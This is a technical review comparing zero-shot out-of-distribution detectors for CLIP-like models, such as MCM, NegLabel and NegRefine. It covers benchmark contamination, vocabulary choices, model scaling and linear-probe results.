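NegLabel does better in both ImageNet comparisons, and its advantage is larger with 1,000 classes than with 200, although the OOD images are the same. On CIFAR-100 it does worse by eight points on average. It also does worse on near OOD for satellite images and textures, and its 55.03% for textures is barely better than guessing.

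Satellite images and textures are hard for CLIP, possibly because their class names don't match the kind of images and captions it learned from. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues call this problem "zero-shot shift". CLIP correctly classified only 70.12% of the satellite images among 19 classes, while a small network trained on such images reached 99.78%. A simple classifier trained on the output of CLIP's image encoder reached 99.59%, so the encoder captures enough information to tell the classes apart, and the weak point is the match between the images and the class names.

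Another difficulty with textures is that the class names are descriptions such as "striped" and "lined", and one image can fit several of them. CLIP's accuracy was 55.76% among 23 classes, and even the classifier trained on its image features reached only 83.70%.

NegLabel's weak near-OOD results on these datasets may come from NegMining, which tends to discard the names of unlisted land types and textures because they are close to the listed ones. NegLabel doesn't have this problem with a photo of a street or a cat when the ID images are satellite images, because ordinary words describe the photo much better than the ID names do.

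Humblot-Renaux and colleagues conclude that OOD prompts bring no gains under zero-shot shift. Their results don't support this for far OOD, where NegLabel beats MCM by 12 points on satellite images and by 4 on textures. NegLabel also has the better overall average on satellite images.

NegLabel's results on CIFAR-100 are harder to explain, because it does worse on far OOD than on near OOD. One possible reason is that few words describe a digit or a house number well, and averaging over 100 groups weakens a match with only one or two labels. The tiny, blurry ID photos may also match unrelated words unusually often. Jiang and colleagues chose NegLabel's settings using ImageNet, and those settings may suit CIFAR-100 poorly.

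Other ID-only scores sometimes beat MCM in this comparison. GL-MCM averaged 79.28% on CIFAR-100 and 81.52% on ImageNet-1k, so NegLabel's lead on ImageNet-1k is 2.4 points over GL-MCM, compared with 3.8 over MCM. On satellite images, MaxLogit averaged over TAG's shuffled prompts reached 84.48%, better than NegLabel.

### Narrow lists of class names

The choice of ID-only score matters even more when all the class names are of one kind. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested detectors separately on birds, cars, food and pets in *Vision Also You Need*, using the usual four far-OOD sets. Their method, MM-OOD, gets an outside label from a language model, generates an image of it, and feeds that image to a model that can process images, which outputs the final label. The table gives the average FPR95 over the four ID datasets.

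| Method | Outside labels | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | None | 5.84% |
| MaxLogit | None | 1.59% |
| EOE | 4 per ID class | 2.02% |
| EOE | 12 per ID class | 1.65% |
| MM-OOD | 4 per ID class | 1.77% |
| MM-OOD | 12 per ID class | 1.43% |

The generated labels seem to remove most of MCM's errors, but the results are almost the same on average as those of MaxLogit, which needs neither these labels nor an image generator. MM-OOD with 12 labels per class had a lower error rate than MaxLogit on food (1.12% against 1.93%) but a higher one on pets (0.55% against 0.20%). Error rates on these far-OOD tests are too low to show much about the remaining differences between methods.

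### Limits of the standard ImageNet test

The four usual OOD sets for ImageNet-1k contain plants, scenes and textures, so a low average FPR95 on them mainly shows that a detector can detect far-OOD images. TINS averages 6.72% on those sets but 57.88% on SSB-hard and NINCO. Mislabelled images in SSB-hard explain only about 20 points of the 57.88%. Benchmarks of fine-grained lookalikes, such as *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, test this weakness more directly.

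Some images in the four usual OOD test sets contain ID objects, which makes the lowest average FPR95 scores hard to interpret. By Bitterwolf and colleagues' counts, a flawless detector that accepted the usual 95% of images with ID objects would have an average FPR95 of about 21%, even if SUN contained no ID objects. CSP, AdaNeg, InterNeg and TINS all score below this figure.

TINS accepts only 12.73% of the Places images. If 59.5% of all Places images show an ID object, TINS must reject at least 79% of those while accepting 95% of the ImageNet images. Some of those rejections may be reasonable, because the object could be small or in the background. But a method that learns from test images can also learn what a typical Places photo looks like, and its benchmark score improves when it rejects such photos, whether or not they show an ID object. Once the average is below about 21%, a further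 drop is weak evidence of better OOD detection.

Researchers also tune their own methods more carefully than their baselines. Yang and colleagues chose three of TINS's main settings using ImageNet-1k and the same four OOD sets they used for its main result. Xu and colleagues likewise chose InterNeg's settings using the test benchmarks. Both methods worked well over a range of settings, so tuning probably doesn't explain their whole advantage.

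Jiang et al., Peng et al., Xu et al. and Yang et al. all list identical MCM results for the four OOD sets, with an average FPR95 of 43.93%, so they are almost certainly repeating one measurement rather than confirming it independently. New runs can give considerably different results. On the bird dataset, MCM's average FPR95 was 7.09% in the original paper and 13.91% in the comparison with MM-OOD.

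A doubtful MCM baseline may exaggerate NegLabel's lead on near OOD. Xu and colleagues list an average AUROC on SSB-hard and NINCO of 60.11% for MCM, a result they took from earlier work, and 75.18% for NegLabel. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran both methods and got 68.90% for MCM and 73.15% for NegLabel. Their MCM figure is more believable. Li, Xiong and colleagues measured 63.88% for MCM on SSB-hard alone, so an average of 60.11% would require only about 56% on NINCO, where Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured 75.06% using the softmax maximum. NegLabel's lead over MCM on these two sets is probably closer to 4 points than to 15.

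## Experiments that change only the added labels

NegLabel and MCM differ in their scores, temperatures and prompt templates as well as their labels, so comparing them can't show how much the labels contribute. A cleaner experiment changes only the list of OOD prompts and keeps the model, score and ID names fixed.

### How many words to add

Jiang and colleagues ran NegLabel on ImageNet-1k with lists of different lengths. For each length they used either the words that NegMining ranks furthest from the ID names or a random sample from WordNet. The table gives the average FPR95 over the four usual far-OOD sets.

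| Negative labels | Chosen by NegMining | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.24% | 45.00% |
| 200 | 46.20% | 40.97% |
| 1,000 | 36.14% | 35.69% |
| 2,000 | 30.42% | 34.99% |
| 5,000 | 26.63% | 34.67% |
| 10,000 | 25.40% | 34.69% |
| 20,000 | 26.56% | 34.23% |
| 50,000 | 31.67% | 34.03% |

With NegMining, performance improves as the list grows to 10,000 words and then gets worse. The words it adds later are closer to the ID names, so ID images match them more often. A list of 50,000 words contains most of the dictionary and does only slightly better than a random list.

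Using only the 100 words ranked highest by NegMining gives an AUROC of 53.16%, close to guessing, while 100 random words give 90.27%. Jiang and colleagues say this is because the top-ranked words are far from the OOD images as well as from the ID images. The best number of words was 2,000 on iNaturalist and 10,000 on the other three OOD sets.

These four sets are a poor guide to the exact best list length, because many of their images show ID objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues didn't check SUN, but the *NegRefine* team did and found ID objects in 26.2% of the images they examined. With that figure included, a flawless detector would have an average FPR95 of about 27% on the four sets. NegLabel's 25.40% is already lower, so a difference of a point or two between list lengths is weak evidence that one is better.

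The same team varied the length of NegLabel's list on four cleaner OOD sets: iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, NINCO and a collection of images that Bitterwolf and colleagues had checked by hand. Average FPR95 was 35.10% with the furthest 15% of the dictionary, 34.68% with 30% and 37.40% with all of it. The pattern is the same, but the differences are much smaller. On NINCO, which has the hardest images of the four, FPR95 was between 67.7% and 68.7% at every length, so adding more words from a general dictionary hardly helps with these near-OOD images.

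The source of the words can matter more than their number. When Jiang and colleagues mined 10,000 labels from a random sample of 70,000 English Wikipedia titles, average FPR95 rose from 25.40% to 47.78%. With French titles it was 54.65%. Nouns and adjectives from another English word list did much better, at 30.59%. MCM, which adds no words, has an FPR95 of 42.74%, better than the result with either set of titles, though Jiang and colleagues describe the results from all these sources as reasonable.

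### Words that match the known classes

Some of the words that NegMining selects describe ID images very well. *NegRefine* identifies two common kinds. One is a subcategory of an ID class, such as "blue-eyed african daisy" when "daisy" is an ID name. CLIP often gives the more specific of two names a higher similarity. For example, one ImageNet photo of a daisy had a similarity of 0.348 to the longer name and 0.319 to "daisy". At NegLabel's temperature of 0.01, that difference gives the wrong label about 18 times as much weight as the right one.

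The other kind is a proper noun. A photo from the ID class "beach" had a similarity of 0.315 to "costa rica" and only 0.275 to "beach", although it wasn't taken in Costa Rica. CLIP's training data probably includes many beach photos with the country's name in the caption.

The team started from the vocabulary of CSP, which adds phrases such as "pinnate-leaved item" to NegLabel's dictionary words. They asked a language model whether each label was a proper noun or a subcategory of any of the ten ID names closest to it. They then removed 1,749 proper nouns and 307 subcategories, about a quarter of the list. They used a language model because WordNet's hierarchy is unreliable for this purpose. For example, it places "african daisy" beside "daisy" instead of under it.

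Removing these labels reduced average FPR95 on the four cleaner sets from 34.47% to 31.88%, with no change to the model or the score. On NINCO it fell from 68.65% to 65.93%. The gain is modest but well above the variation between runs. Four different language models gave almost the same results in the full method. The subcategories seem to do more harm per label than the proper nouns. In a separate test that already used the new score described below, removing only the 307 subcategories lowered FPR95 by 0.88 points, and removing only the 1,749 proper nouns lowered it by 0.61.

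Filtering can't help when a negative label correctly describes something else in an ID photo. In one example, a photo of a bee on a flower matches "tickseed sunflower" (0.319) better than "bee" (0.302). *NegRefine* therefore also changes the score. It joins an ID name and a negative label into one text, such as "bee and tickseed sunflower", and checks whether this matches the image better than the negative label alone. If $s_{ij}$ is the image's similarity to the joint text and $\tilde{s}_j$ its similarity to the negative label, the extra score is

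$$S_{\text{MM}}(x)=\max_{i,j}\frac{\exp(s_{ij}(x)/\tau)}{\exp(s_{ij}(x)/\tau)+\exp(\tilde{s}_j(x)/\tau)}$$

The maximum covers the five best ID names and the five best negative labels. For the bee, the joint text has a similarity of 0.344, which gives a score of about 0.92. If the ID name had added nothing, the score would be 0.5. The full method adds twice this score to NegLabel's and reaches an average FPR95 of 30.12%. The better list alone can account for about 2.6 of the 4.35 points that the full method gains over CSP.

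### Lookalikes from inside ImageNet

The 655 images in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* are a harder test because people have already mistaken them for ID images. They come from ImageNet-1k's validation set, where each has an ID label, but none shows an ID object. One shows a fish, the Denison barb, labeled "electric ray", and another shows a concert tuba labeled "French horn". ImageNet's creators collected these images the same way as the ID images, so a detector can't rely much on differences in style or resolution.

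An earlier project called ReImageNet had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 of them without an ImageNet class. The *Fi-ImageNet-1k* team had two trained annotators examine each of these, using five kinds of evidence:

- a description of the image by the language model GPT-5.4
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original ImageNet label
- the ID classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image
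- other ID classes that annotators often confuse with the original label

The annotators worked independently and had to give an image a specific name before they could call it OOD. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and all three had to agree. They accepted 655 images as OOD, covering 522 classes, returned 962 to the ID set and left out 980 as ambiguous. This checking was necessary because 197 of the 474 images that ReImageNet had marked as showing no ImageNet class contained an ID object.

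The team then tested several vocabularies with eight CLIP-like models. They used NegLabel's summed score without its groups, at a temperature of 0.01. The table gives the mean FPR95 over the models.

| Added labels | Number of labels | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None (best ID-only score for each model) | 0 | 77.8% |
| WordNet words chosen by NegMining | 5,000 | 74.6% |
| EOE's generated names | 500 | 70.2% |
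| Generated siblings of each ID class | about 19,600 | 58.6% |
| WordNet words and siblings together | about 24,600 | 58.8% |
| True names of the OOD images | 522 | 13.8% |

EOE also subtracts a penalty in its score, so its row reflects more than the change of labels. But changing the penalty's weight, even to zero, moved FPR95 by at most two points.

To make the sibling list, the team asked GPT-5.4 for 20 things that people could easily confuse with each ID class in a photograph. These might include "dutch shepherd" for "german shepherd" and "ticket kiosk" for "cash machine". The instructions ruled out subtypes, synonyms and broader categories, which should avoid many of the errors that *NegRefine* corrects. NegMining tends to discard siblings like these.

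The 77.8% is generous to ID-only scores in one respect, because the team tried seven of them and chose the best for each model by its results on these same images, which a user couldn't do. MCM alone averaged 79.7%, but the team ran it at a temperature of 0.01, and it usually does better at 1 on ImageNet-1k. The team also used the test images to choose the length of the WordNet list and the instruction for EOE.

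WordNet's advantage of 3.2 points over the best ID-only scores corresponds to about 21 images. The standard error of a single FPR95 on 655 images can be almost two points, so this is weak evidence that dictionary words help here. The siblings' advantage of 19 points, or about 126 images, is too large to explain by sampling error. The benchmark may still favour the siblings a little, since GPT-5.4 wrote them and also helped the annotators identify the images. Things that GPT-5.4 can't name may have been more likely to end up among the ambiguous images.

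EOE's result depends heavily on the instruction. Its fine-grained instruction gave the 70.2%, while the far-OOD instruction gave 78.4% and the near-OOD one 83.4%. The team had marked 358 of the images as especially close to their original ID class, such as another breed or a related species. On those, the near-OOD instruction, which excludes close relatives of the ID classes, gave an FPR95 of 94.9%, against 83.1% for MCM. EOE also varied a lot between runs with the same fine-grained instruction, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points across 30 generated lists.

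### What the true names show

The 13.8% comes from using a list of the correct names for the test images, which a user wouldn't have, so it doesn't measure the performance of a usable detector. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* treats the figure as an empirical lower bound on FPR95, an estimate of how well the models could do with an ideal vocabulary.

The result with the true names isn't a strict mathematical bound, because other wordings or additional labels could do better. On the four usual far-OOD sets, for example, TINS gets 6.72%, which is better than the 14.69% Jiang and colleagues got with the true names.

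The result is still strong evidence that the models' image vectors contain enough information to tell most of these lookalikes from ID images once the right text is available. This fits the argument that ID-only scores lack information about the unknown classes.

The 45-point gap between the siblings and the true names has two possible causes. The sibling list lacks many of the right names, and it contains thousands of irrelevant ones that ID images might match. Adding the 522 true names to the sibling list would separate the two effects. The team don't report that experiment, but they pooled ten generated sibling lists and varied how many labels they kept per ID class. Mean FPR95 was about 59% with 20 to 40 labels per class and 60.9% with all of them, about 74 per class. Extra labels seem to raise FPR95 only slightly, so missing names probably explain most of the gap.

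### The same labels on other test sets

The sibling list works well on *Fi-ImageNet-1k* but not on every test set. The next table gives mean FPR95 over the same eight models for selected test sets. The true names are available only for sets that label every image.

| OOD set | MCM | WordNet | Siblings | Both lists | True names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 41.8% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% | – |
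| Places | 58.7% | 47.7% | 73.4% | 63.1% | – |
| Textures | 55.3% | 66.4% | 72.4% | 67.9% | 7.5% |
| NINCO | 60.9% | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% | 5.3% |
| SSB-hard | 78.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 22.9% |
| *Fi-ImageNet-1k* | 79.7% | 74.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% | 13.8% |

Added labels help when they cover the kind of thing the OOD images show. With WordNet's plant names, detection on iNaturalist is almost perfect. The sibling list has few plants, because few ImageNet-1k classes are plants, and it barely improves on MCM there. On Places, adding the siblings gives considerably worse detection than MCM does.

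Combining the lists gives the best result on NINCO and SSB-hard, whose images vary more in how closely they resemble ID classes. Across 13 test sets, not counting *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the combined list averaged 46.8%, WordNet 47.2% and the siblings 58.3%. The combined list is therefore a reasonable default for a user who doesn't know what to expect, although it does much worse on Places than WordNet alone.

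On Textures, all three lists do worse than MCM. The prompt template is a likely reason, since results depend on its wording as well as on the labels. Most of the eight templates in these tests contain the word "photo", and Jiang and colleagues found that NegLabel's FPR95 on Textures was 72.11% with "A photo of a ..." and 43.56% with "The nice ...".

With the true names, FPR95 is also lower than it should be on two contaminated datasets. Some images in Textures and SSB-hard contain an ID object, so a flawless detector would have an FPR95 of about 24% on Textures and 40% on SSB-hard. The true names give 7.5% and 22.9%, so the detector must be rejecting many of those images. NINCO and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* don't have this problem, so their low figures are more convincing.

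### When the vocabulary contains the test classes

NegLabel's dictionary may contain the names of a test's OOD classes, which could give it some of the answers. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a rule that when detectors train on example OOD images, the classes in those images must not overlap with the test's OOD classes. NegLabel doesn't train on anything, but its dictionary can create the same overlap.

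Jiang and colleagues answer the charge of cheating by comparing their method to testing CLIP on familiar subjects. This is a good answer because NegMining builds its list without using information about the test. Their condition that the dictionary must be large enough is less convincing, because NegLabel keeps only 10,000 of the dictionary's words, the number that worked best on the benchmark.

Overlap is also less of an advantage than it may seem. ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, so WordNet contains the names of the SSB-hard classes. WordNet labels still gave an FPR95 of 62.3% on that set, compared with 22.9% with the true names alone. NegMining presumably discards most of the SSB-hard names.

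A method that keeps close words is more exposed to the objection. Fu, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *CLIPScope*, select the WordNet nouns nearest to the ID names as well as the furthest ones, in order to cover near OOD. They specify that the detector has no access to the true OOD labels, which rules out copying the answers but not finding them in WordNet. The nearest nouns may also be synonyms of ID names. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on two other parts of their score to compensate:

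$$S_{\text{CLIPScope}}(x)=\frac{p_1(x)\,p_2(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

Here $p_1$ is the maximum softmax probability over the ID names, $p_2$ is the summed score with the added nouns, and $p_0$ is the share of earlier test images that CLIP assigned to the same ID class. Images assigned to a frequently predicted class therefore get lower scores.

Fu and colleagues justify this penalty by assuming that an image is equally likely to be OOD whichever class CLIP assigns it to. Under that assumption, a frequently predicted class would contain more OOD images but not a higher proportion of them, so the assumption gives no reason to penalise the class. The penalty makes more sense on ImageNet's validation set, which has the same number of images for each class, so a class predicted unusually often may well be attracting OOD images. But with a wildlife camera that mostly photographs deer, the penalty would lower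 the scores of real deer. Because *CLIPScope* also changes the score and learns from earlier images, its overall results can't show how much the nearby nouns contribute.

The overlap matters mainly because it affects how far the benchmark results generalise. On iNaturalist, Jiang and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 1.91% with NegLabel's mined words and 1.47% with the true names of the OOD classes. When they mined Wikipedia titles instead, FPR95 rose to 20.89%. They don't report a direct test, which would delete the OOD class names and their synonyms from WordNet before mining, then compare the result with deleting the same number of random words. Until someone runs that test, NegLabel's iNaturalist results are good evidence that it detects things with suitable names in a dictionary, but much weaker evidence that it detects anything else.

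## Comparisons across larger and newer models

Most of the results so far come from CLIP-B/16, one of the smaller models that OpenAI released in 2021. A larger or newer model might improve ID-only scores such as MCM, but they would not necessarily catch up with methods that add OOD prompts, because the model may also match the added labels to images more accurately.

### MCM with larger models

Ming and colleagues ran MCM on ImageNet-1k with three of OpenAI's CLIP models. CLIP-B/16 and the larger CLIP-L/14 use vision transformers as image encoders, while RN50x4 uses a ResNet, an older design. The table gives the FPR95 for each.

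| OOD set | RN50x4 | CLIP-B/16 | CLIP-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 44.51% | 30.91% | 28.38% |
| SUN | 35.11% | 37.59% | 29.00% |
| Places | 43.74% | 44.69% | 35.42% |
| Textures | 57.73% | 57.77% | 59.88% |
| Average | 45.27% | 42.74% | 38.17% |

Moving from CLIP-B/16 to CLIP-L/14 lowers the average FPR95 by 4.57 points and raises zero-shot classification accuracy by 6.27 points, to 73.28%. Nearly all of the reduction in FPR95 comes from SUN and Places. The reduction is small on iNaturalist, and the larger model does worse on Textures. The drop on Places is hard to interpret because both models have a lower FPR95 than the roughly 57% a flawless detector would get on that dataset.

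Models with more parameters don't always perform better. RN50x4 has more than CLIP-B/16 (178 million versus 150 million) but does worse on average, entirely because of its results on iNaturalist. Prompt wording also matters. Averaging five templates with CLIP-L/14 brought a further gain about two-thirds as large as the gain from switching to that bigger model.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also found that MCM improves with larger models. They ran it on OpenAI's ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. ViT-B/32 is about the same size as ViT-B/16 but divides the image into coarser patches. Average AUROC was higher with ViT-L/14 than with ViT-B/32 on all five ID datasets, rising from 79.11% to 82.36% on ImageNet-1k and from 75.54% to 87.89% on satellite images. But with textures as the ID classes, ViT-B/16 did worse than ViT-B/32.

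On ImageNet-1k, moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 raised AUROC from 68.90% to 73.28% on near OOD, but only from 91.33% to 91.45% on far OOD.

The broadest evidence comes from *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024), which reports MCM results for 84 CLIP models. The models differ in their image encoders and were trained on between 3 million and 2 billion image–text pairs. With ImageNet as the ID dataset, among models trained on data from the same source, those that classified ID images more accurately also tended to detect OOD images better. The correlation held on the four usual OOD sets, on ImageNet-O and on NINCO.

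The main sources of training data were OpenAI's private collection and LAION. At the same ID accuracy, models trained on OpenAI's data detected OOD images better than LAION models on three of the OOD sets. The source mattered more than the amount, so accuracy alone isn't a safe way to compare models from different sources. The ranking of the sources may also depend on the score, because in Wang and colleagues' tests MaxLogit did much better with a LAION model than it had with OpenAI's, though with different prompts.

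A link between accuracy and MCM's performance makes sense, since both depend on the correct name standing out from the others. But Tu and colleagues found that prompts written by language models made CLIP more accurate without reliably helping it detect OOD images. They didn't test any OOD prompts, so their results concern only how well MCM works and can't show whether the gap between MCM and methods that add outside labels shrinks.

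### The gap on the usual far-OOD sets

NegLabel gains less than MCM from the larger model on the four usual sets. Its average FPR95 is 25.40% with CLIP-B/16 and 24.81% with CLIP-L/14, so its lead over MCM falls from 17.3 points to 13.4. Peng and colleagues got 23.80% for NegLabel with a version of CLIP-L/14 that takes 336-pixel images instead of the usual 224, which would make the lead 14.4 points over the same MCM CLIP-L/14 score.

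In their figures for the separate OOD sets, the lead is smaller than with CLIP-B/16 on SUN (7 points, down from 17) and Places (4, down from 9), but larger on Textures (19, up from 14). On iNaturalist it stays close to 28 points.

This is weak evidence that larger models close the gap between MCM and NegLabel. With CLIP-B/16, NegLabel was already below the roughly 27% that a flawless detector would average on these contaminated sets, so it had little room to improve meaningfully, while MCM had much more.

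Among the smaller models, methods that add outside labels improve with better image encoders. *OT-DETECTOR* (2025), which introduces another zero-shot detector, reports EOE's average FPR95 as 34.47% with a ResNet-50, 31.72% with ViT-B/32 and 30.09% with ViT-B/16. NegLabel's falls from 27.92% with ViT-B/32 to 25.40% with ViT-B/16.

### NegLabel and MCM on the same three models

The comparison by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues is better suited to measuring the gap because they ran both methods themselves and all three models have the same training data and input resolution. The table gives NegLabel's lead over MCM in AUROC points, with negative numbers where MCM did better.

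| ID dataset | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, average | 3.04 | 3.78 | 3.97 |
| ImageNet-1k, near OOD | 2.59 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| ImageNet-1k, far OOD | 3.51 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| ImageNet-200, average | 0.59 | 1.27 | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-100, average | 2.04 | −7.93 | −12.57 |
| Satellite images, average | 1.94 | 2.84 | −1.41 |
| Textures, average | −6.44 | −1.52 | −1.64 |

On ImageNet-1k, the gap between NegLabel and MCM grows slightly from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14, and all of the growth is on near OOD. The growth is clearer as a share of MCM's errors. On average, NegLabel ranks 15% fewer ID–OOD pairs in the wrong order than MCM does with ViT-B/32, 19% fewer with ViT-B/16 and 23% fewer with ViT-L/14.

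NegLabel's lead is smaller over stronger ID-only scores, but this conclusion still holds. On ImageNet-1k, GL-MCM was the best ID-only score with the two smaller models, and the softmax maximum with TAG's shuffled prompts was the best with ViT-L/14. NegLabel beat the best ID-only score by 2.4 points with each of the smaller models and by 3.1 points with ViT-L/14. TAG's score was worse than MCM with both smaller models, so a ranking of ID-only scores on one CLIP model may not hold on another.

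The result is the opposite on CIFAR-100, but model size can't explain all of it. NegLabel's far-OOD AUROC drops from 80.12% with ViT-B/32 to 66.77% with ViT-B/16, although the two models are about the same size. With ViT-L/14 it is only 67.32%. MCM's average rises by almost six points between ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, so NegLabel falls further behind MCM.

On satellite images, MCM overtakes NegLabel because it narrows the gap on far OOD. Its far-OOD AUROC rises from 86.81% with ViT-B/16 to 94.50% with ViT-L/14, while NegLabel was already at 98.49% and had little room to improve. On near OOD, MCM beats NegLabel by 6 to 8.5 points with all three models.

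A larger CLIP can narrow, widen or reverse the gap, depending on the ID dataset. The ImageNet result is probably the best guide for everyday photographs, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

### Newer models and lookalike images

The next table compares newer models on the lookalikes in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. It lists the models by their accuracy on ImageNet-1k with corrected labels. The middle columns give FPR95, and each lead is the number of points by which the added labels improve on the best ID-only score. AIMv2 comes from Apple, MetaCLIP 2 and PE-Core from Meta, and both SigLIP models from Google. OpenCLIP-H/14 is an open version of CLIP.

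| Model | Accuracy | Best ID-only score | WordNet words | Generated siblings | WordNet's lead | Siblings' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 73.5% | 87.0% | 80.2% | 73.4% | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 81.3% | 84.0% | 75.3% | 63.3% | 8.7 | 20.7 |
| AIMv2-L | 83.2% | 82.9% | 75.1% | 60.6% | 7.8 | 22.3 |
| MetaCLIP2-H/14 | 86.6% | 76.3% | 77.3% | 55.1% | −1.0 | 21.2 |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 87.8% | 71.8% | 74.0% | 55.6% | −2.2 | 16.2 |
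| PE-Core-L/14 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 74.8% | 55.5% | 1.4 | 20.7 |
| OpenCLIP-H/14 | 88.5% | 72.5% | 71.1% | 53.6% | 1.4 | 18.9 |
| SigLIP2-g | 88.6% | 71.8% | 68.9% | 51.3% | 2.9 | 20.5 |

Detection with ID-only scores clearly improves with the newer models and broadly follows the models' accuracy, even though their training data comes from different sources. In the best case, the scores still accept more than 70% of the lookalikes.

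The advantage over using the known class names alone shrinks in more accurate models for some added labels but not others. WordNet labels lead by an average of 7.8 points for the three least accurate models and only 0.5 for the other five. The lead from sibling labels is smallest for CLIP-B/16, though it doesn't keep growing as accuracy rises. EOE's generated names lead by 4.3 to 10.7 points, with no clear trend.

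The newer models are much better at recognising the right name when it is on the list. With the true names of the OOD images, FPR95 falls from 33.6% for CLIP-B/16 to 21.5% for CLIP-L/14 and 6.0% for SigLIP2-g. This may explain why dictionary words and siblings behave differently. The improvement helps siblings more, because NegMining tends to discard names so close to the ID classes.

WordNet words do worse than the best ID-only score in two cases, by 1.0 and 2.2 points, but these deficits are too small to take seriously. They correspond to about 7 and 14 of the 655 images, and a single FPR95 on that many images has a 95% margin of error of up to 3.9 points. Testing both detectors on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but if they disagreed on a fifth of the images, the margin for the difference would still be about 3.4 points. The siblings' leads are far outside these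 margins.

The comparison also favours the ID-only scores, because *Fi-ImageNet-1k* picks the best one for each model but keeps the WordNet list at 5,000 words for all of them. Choosing the list length separately for each model might restore a small lead for the WordNet method.

Between OpenAI's two models, WordNet's lead rises from 6.8 points with CLIP-B/16 to 8.7 with CLIP-L/14, and the siblings' lead rises from 13.6 to 20.7. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also measured a growing near-OOD lead on ImageNet-1k. WordNet's lead disappears only among models from other developers, so differences in training could be the cause.

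### What changes along with model size

Size, training data and training method all vary among the eight models. MetaCLIP2-H/14 and SigLIP2-g both have about 1.9 billion parameters, yet their best ID-only results differ by 4.5 points. SigLIP-SO400M has less than half the parameters of SigLIP2-g but the same ID-only result.

The training objective may matter because MCM and NegLabel use a softmax. CLIP's training applies a softmax across the texts in a batch for each image, much like a softmax over class names. SigLIP's training instead classifies each image–text pair separately as a match or a mismatch, so its similarities could behave differently in a detector's softmax.

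Using the same temperature for every model doesn't make the comparison fair either. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* used 0.01 throughout. If the differences between one model's similarities are half as large as another's, using 0.01 for both has the same effect as giving the first model twice the temperature. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues instead ran MCM at a temperature of 1, so their MCM trend and the trend on the lookalikes come from scores that rank images differently.

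The models also differ in input resolution. On the lookalikes, CLIP-B/16 received 224-pixel images and CLIP-L/14 received 336-pixel ones, so even the two OpenAI models differ in more than size. The effect of resolution may be small, since the 336-pixel version of CLIP-L/14 improved NegLabel's FPR95 by about one point on the usual far-OOD sets.

The text encoder usually changes as well. CLIP-B/16 represents each text with 512 numbers and CLIP-L/14 with 768. A new text encoder changes the distances that NegMining uses to choose words, so NegLabel may have a different vocabulary for each model. A change in NegLabel's lead could then come from the words, the image encoder or both.

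Many other comparisons avoid these problems by using only one model, but they can't show a trend across models. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) runs MCM, GL-MCM, NegLabel, EOE and CLIPN on the same CLIP-B/16. *NegRefine* compares several CLIP models, but only for methods that add labels.

### A controlled test

A controlled test would train models of different sizes on the same image–text pairs, with the same objective, input resolution and total number of examples seen, counting repeats. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) shows why the total matters. When the training data grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, the ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 models improved clearly if they saw 34 billion examples, but didn't improve, or got worse, if they saw only 3 or 13 billion.

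The models from that project would be a good starting point because they vary size, data and training length separately. The project measured their classification accuracy and robustness but didn't compare OOD detectors. *Scaling (Down) CLIP* (2024) removes another confound by keeping the text encoder the same size while the image encoder grows from ViT-Ti/16 to ViT-L/16, but joint training can still change the text vectors.

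The test should therefore run NegLabel once with the same list of negative labels for every model, to measure how much better a larger model uses the same vocabulary. A second run should repeat NegMining for each model, as a user would. Both runs should use the same ID names and prompt templates. The temperatures for MCM and NegLabel should come from the same tuning procedure, on images that aren't in the final test.

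Test images without ID objects would avoid the floor that affects the usual far-OOD sets. NINCO's 5,879 images would reduce the margin of error for a single FPR95 to at most 1.3 points. A separate far-OOD test would still be needed because the ImageNet gap changed differently on near and far OOD.

Nobody seems to have published such a test for MCM and NegLabel. The closest is *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026), which compares two detectors on frozen small, base and large versions of the image model DINOv3. One measures an image's distance from the overall distribution of ID images, and the other uses a small diffusion model to estimate how typical the image is of its local region of that distribution. On average across nine vision tasks, both detectors improved with larger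 models, and the difference between them almost disappeared.

That result shows that the choice of detector can matter less as models grow, but it may not apply to MCM and NegLabel. Barkley and colleagues fitted both of their detectors to the same unlabelled ID images, so a better representation could make that information easier for either detector to use. A better image encoder would not give MCM the added words that NegLabel uses.

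## Comparisons after fine-tuning on the known classes

A detector trained on images of the ID classes is no longer zero-shot. Both ID-only detectors and those that add outside labels can use such images, so a fair comparison gives both the same images. Comparing a trained ID-only detector with zero-shot NegLabel instead tests whether collecting images helps more than adding outside labels.

### Linear probing

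Linear probing keeps CLIP's image encoder fixed and trains a single linear layer to predict the ID class from the image vector. This layer replaces the text vectors, so the class names are no longer used. Ming and colleagues trained one on ImageNet-1k and tried two scores on its outputs. The table shows average FPR95 on the four usual far-OOD sets, with the zero-shot figures for comparison.

| Detector | ID images | CLIP-B | CLIP-L |
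|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, maximum softmax | Yes | 59.89% | 53.71% |
| Linear probe, energy | Yes | 35.92% | 29.42% |
| MCM | No | 42.74% | 38.17% |
| NegLabel | No | 25.40% | 24.81% |

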